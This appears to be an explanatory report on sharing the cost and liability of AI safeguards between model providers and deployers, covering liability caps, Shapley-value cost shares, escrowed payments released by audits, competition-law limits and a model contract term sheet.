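On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case followed the break-in at Hugging Face and other alleged attacks. The court has not yet ruled, but a victory for the state could greatly increase what providers expect to lose by neglecting isolation and monitoring. Deployers have little reason to pay for those measures, so liability could lead providers to adopt them where a cost-sharing scheme would not.

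None of these cases provides a formula for dividing a loss between a provider and a deployer. Hilbert lists the lack of one among the remaining gaps and suggests grading each firm's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Reed and colleagues would also consider how much each firm contributed, knew and controlled, and what it could have prevented. Both approaches could produce quite different shares from the Shapley value, which does not depend on who caused the fault. The firms could use the Shapley value to divide the cost of prevention and a fault-based rule to divide losses that happen anyway, but they should state this division clearly in the contract.

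### What providers promise in their standard terms

How much of a loss a deployer can recover from a model provider often depends on their contract. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited the provider's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits. Their main indemnities, or promises to cover claims made by others, concerned copyright and other intellectual property, not harm from a model's dangerous advice. Both companies revise their terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so anyone designing a cost-sharing arrangement needs to check the contract in force.

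Such a cap leaves most of a serious loss with the deployer. Suppose the app developer pays $40,000 a year for the model and has a 1% annual chance of losing $500,000. Even if the provider accepts full responsibility, the developer can recover only $40,000, so its expected penalty falls from $5,000 to $4,600. If the cap were ten times the annual fee, the developer's expected penalty would fall to $1,000 and the provider's would rise by $3,600.

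Raising the cap on a provider's liability may not substitute for a cost-sharing scheme. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so the provider recovers the extra liability through higher fees and does not invest more. The firms should therefore agree on the cap and the fee together, before the provider invests.

### Joint investment, compensation or information

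A game-theory model of one retailer and its suppliers, in which an attack on one firm can spread to others, compares making investment decisions jointly, compensating each other for losses and sharing information. Without coordination, the firms free-ride and spend too little on security. In the model's numerical tests, joint decisions and compensation raised investment and lowered expected costs more than information sharing did. The tests assumed ten suppliers and a retailer with about five times as much to lose as any of them, so they show that such a difference is possible but not how large it would be for AI firms.

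The running example suggests why compensation can work. Suppose the provider promises to pay part of any loss its model causes a deployer, and the firms fix the access fee in advance. This illustrative calculation treats the deployer's whole penalty of 50 as caused by the model. If the promise is worth 12, a deployer without a filter would still bear 38. It therefore keeps its filter, at a total cost of 35, and never has a claim, so the provider has no additional reason to invest.

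A promise worth 16 changes the outcome because the deployer would then bear only 34 without its filter, so it drops the filter. If all three deployers do this, the provider faces a loss of 30 + 3 × 16 = 78 and installs the safeguard for 60 instead. This leaves the provider 30 worse off than before, so it would want at least 10 more in fees from each deployer. Each can afford this because it saves 25. A promise has this effect only if it covers enough of the loss.

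Information sharing saves less. For example, if the provider told deployers exactly when its model tends to invent doses, they could buy a simpler filter for 15 instead of 25.

| Arrangement | What the firms do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Each deployer buys a filter for 25 | 135 |
| Information sharing | Each deployer buys a filter for 15 | 105 |
| Compensation worth more than 15 per deployer | Provider installs the safeguard | 90 |
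| Joint investment | Provider installs the safeguard | 90 |

Better information also makes it harder to get deployers to fund the safeguard. Once filters cost only 15, the safeguard would save the four firms another 15 instead of 45. Two deployers could no longer gain by funding it alone, so all three would have to contribute.

The AI Act's duties between firms are mainly to share information, the weakest of the three arrangements compared here. The Product Liability Directive supports a form of compensation, but only after an injury or another loss it covers. Firms that want joint investment have to arrange it themselves.

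Compensation is easier to add to an existing contract than joint investment, especially if the provider offers every customer the same terms and recovers the cost through its fees. But if one fault harms every customer, the provider may be unable to compensate them all. Joint investment pays for prevention before harm occurs, though the contributors need to know that the provider did the work.

### Checking that the provider delivers

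Under the Shapley value, the three deployers pay the provider a total of 46.25 towards the safeguard. If they pay it all in advance, the provider can keep the money without delivering the safeguard. It would save the safeguard's cost of 60 but bear its usual penalty of 30, leaving it 30 better off than if it had delivered. The deployers therefore need to make at least 30 of their payment conditional on delivery.

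An independent account is the simplest way to do this. The deployers could pay 16.25 at the start and keep the other 30 in the account until the safeguard passes a test. This also protects the provider, because the deployers can't demand a discount after the provider has done the work.

Tests make mistakes, however. If an audit detects a missing safeguard only 80% of the time, the provider might skip the work and hope to pass. The deployers then have to hold back at least 37.50, since 80% of that is 30. If the audit also fails 10% of working safeguards, the amount rises to about 42.90:

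amount held back × (0.8 − 0.1) = 30

With 46.25 available, the gap between the two percentages has to be at least 65 percentage points. A less reliable audit calls for an additional penalty for failing, or a better test. (These figures are also illustrative.)

The test needs a precise target, because a clause such as "make the model safer" is impossible to enforce. The medical app's clause would name the model version and require the provider to cut the rate of invented doses from 2% to 1%, without making the model worse at recording clearly audible doses. Distinguishing these rates takes about 2,300 test cases per version, as calculated earlier. The auditor should keep the cases secret from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass the test.

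Schnurr suggests that the auditor publish general information, share more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive evidence to a regulator or a trusted third party. Deployers could then receive a verdict without seeing the provider's security weaknesses. Article 25 doesn't provide for this use of a third party, but Schnurr thinks the parties can arrange it by contract and that the AI Office's planned model terms could standardise the wording.

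Audits required by law may eventually provide some of this verification. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of general safety practices would probably not show whether the medical app still gives made-up doses. But the same auditor might run the scheme's test at a lower cost, because it would already have access to the company.

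A fine-tuner's payment should not depend only on the safeguard passing the provider's test. Part of it could depend on the fine-tuner's own test of whether the safeguard survives fine-tuning. The agreement should specify in advance the training method and data for this test. Otherwise, a fine-tuner could damage the safeguard through careless training and ask for its money back, which would be unfair to the provider.

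A safeguard can also disappear when the provider replaces the model. If deployers pay for a year and the provider switches to a model without the safeguard after eight months, the deployers should get a third of their contribution back or keep access to the old version.

### Agreements among competitors

Some contributors will compete with each other, as the travel agencies do. Competition law in the EU and the United States allows many joint projects between rivals but strictly limits agreements on prices and output. EU law can permit an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. American courts usually weigh a joint project's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat plain price-fixing as illegal regardless of any benefits.

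Sharing the cost of a safeguard can be justified by its obvious benefit. But the agencies would get into trouble if they agreed to add the same "AI safety fee" to every booking, so each has to decide alone whether to pass its contribution on to customers.

How the scheme charges agencies can also affect prices. Suppose every agency pays $1 per booking into the fund, and the fund returns most of the money in equal shares at the end of the year. Each additional booking costs every agency $1 more, so they all have a reason to raise their prices, and they later get most of the money back. Competition authorities could reasonably see this as a way to raise prices together. A fixed annual contribution avoids the problem because it doesn't change the cost of an additional booking.

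Calculating Shapley shares requires figures on losses, filters and use of the model, which could reveal a firm's costs or plans to its rivals. This is another reason to use an independent administrator, which would tell each firm only its own bill. The deployers also shouldn't agree with one another to weaken their separate safeguards once the provider has improved the model, though each can decide independently to drop its filter if its own tests support doing so.

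Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint purchasing generally carries little risk when the buyers' combined share is no more than 15% of both the market they buy from and the market they sell in. A scheme that needs most of a provider's customers could exceed these limits. That doesn't make it illegal, but its members would need a more careful legal assessment.

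A dominant provider could also face a complaint of abusing its position if it withholds its safer model from non-payers or charges them far more than the safeguard costs. Opening membership to any deployer on published terms would reduce this risk, while admitting every agency except one troublesome competitor would increase it.

### A model term sheet

A lawyer would have to adapt these terms to the country and the firms involved, but an agreement should cover at least the following:

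| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | The model versions, the fault to reduce, the test, the pass mark, and the largest acceptable loss of usefulness |
| Existing duties | The safety work that the provider already does or that the law requires, which contributors don't pay for |
| Cost | The expenses that count, the records the provider must keep, a maximum total, and who pays if the work overruns |
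| Shares | The formula, the administrator, and a limit so that no deployer pays more than its own protection would cost |
| Start | How many firms must sign and by when, with a full refund if too few do |
| Access fee | A fixed fee or formula for the contribution period, agreed before the provider invests |
| Payment | The advance, the amount held in an independent account, and the test result that releases it |
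| Audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor, what access it gets, and who settles disputes |
| Adaptation | What fine-tuners may change, who retests the model, and what happens if the safeguard doesn't survive |
| Liability | The cap for losses that the safeguard should have prevented, each firm's share of an injury award, and the insurance each must hold |
| Information | Notice of model changes, known faults and incidents, and access to evidence if a customer sues |
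| Joining and leaving | The price for latecomers, the notice period, and what a departing firm still owes |
| Competition | Separate decisions on prices and filters, confidential cost data, and open membership |
| End | Refunds if the provider withdraws the safeguard early, and a date for deciding whether to fund the next model |
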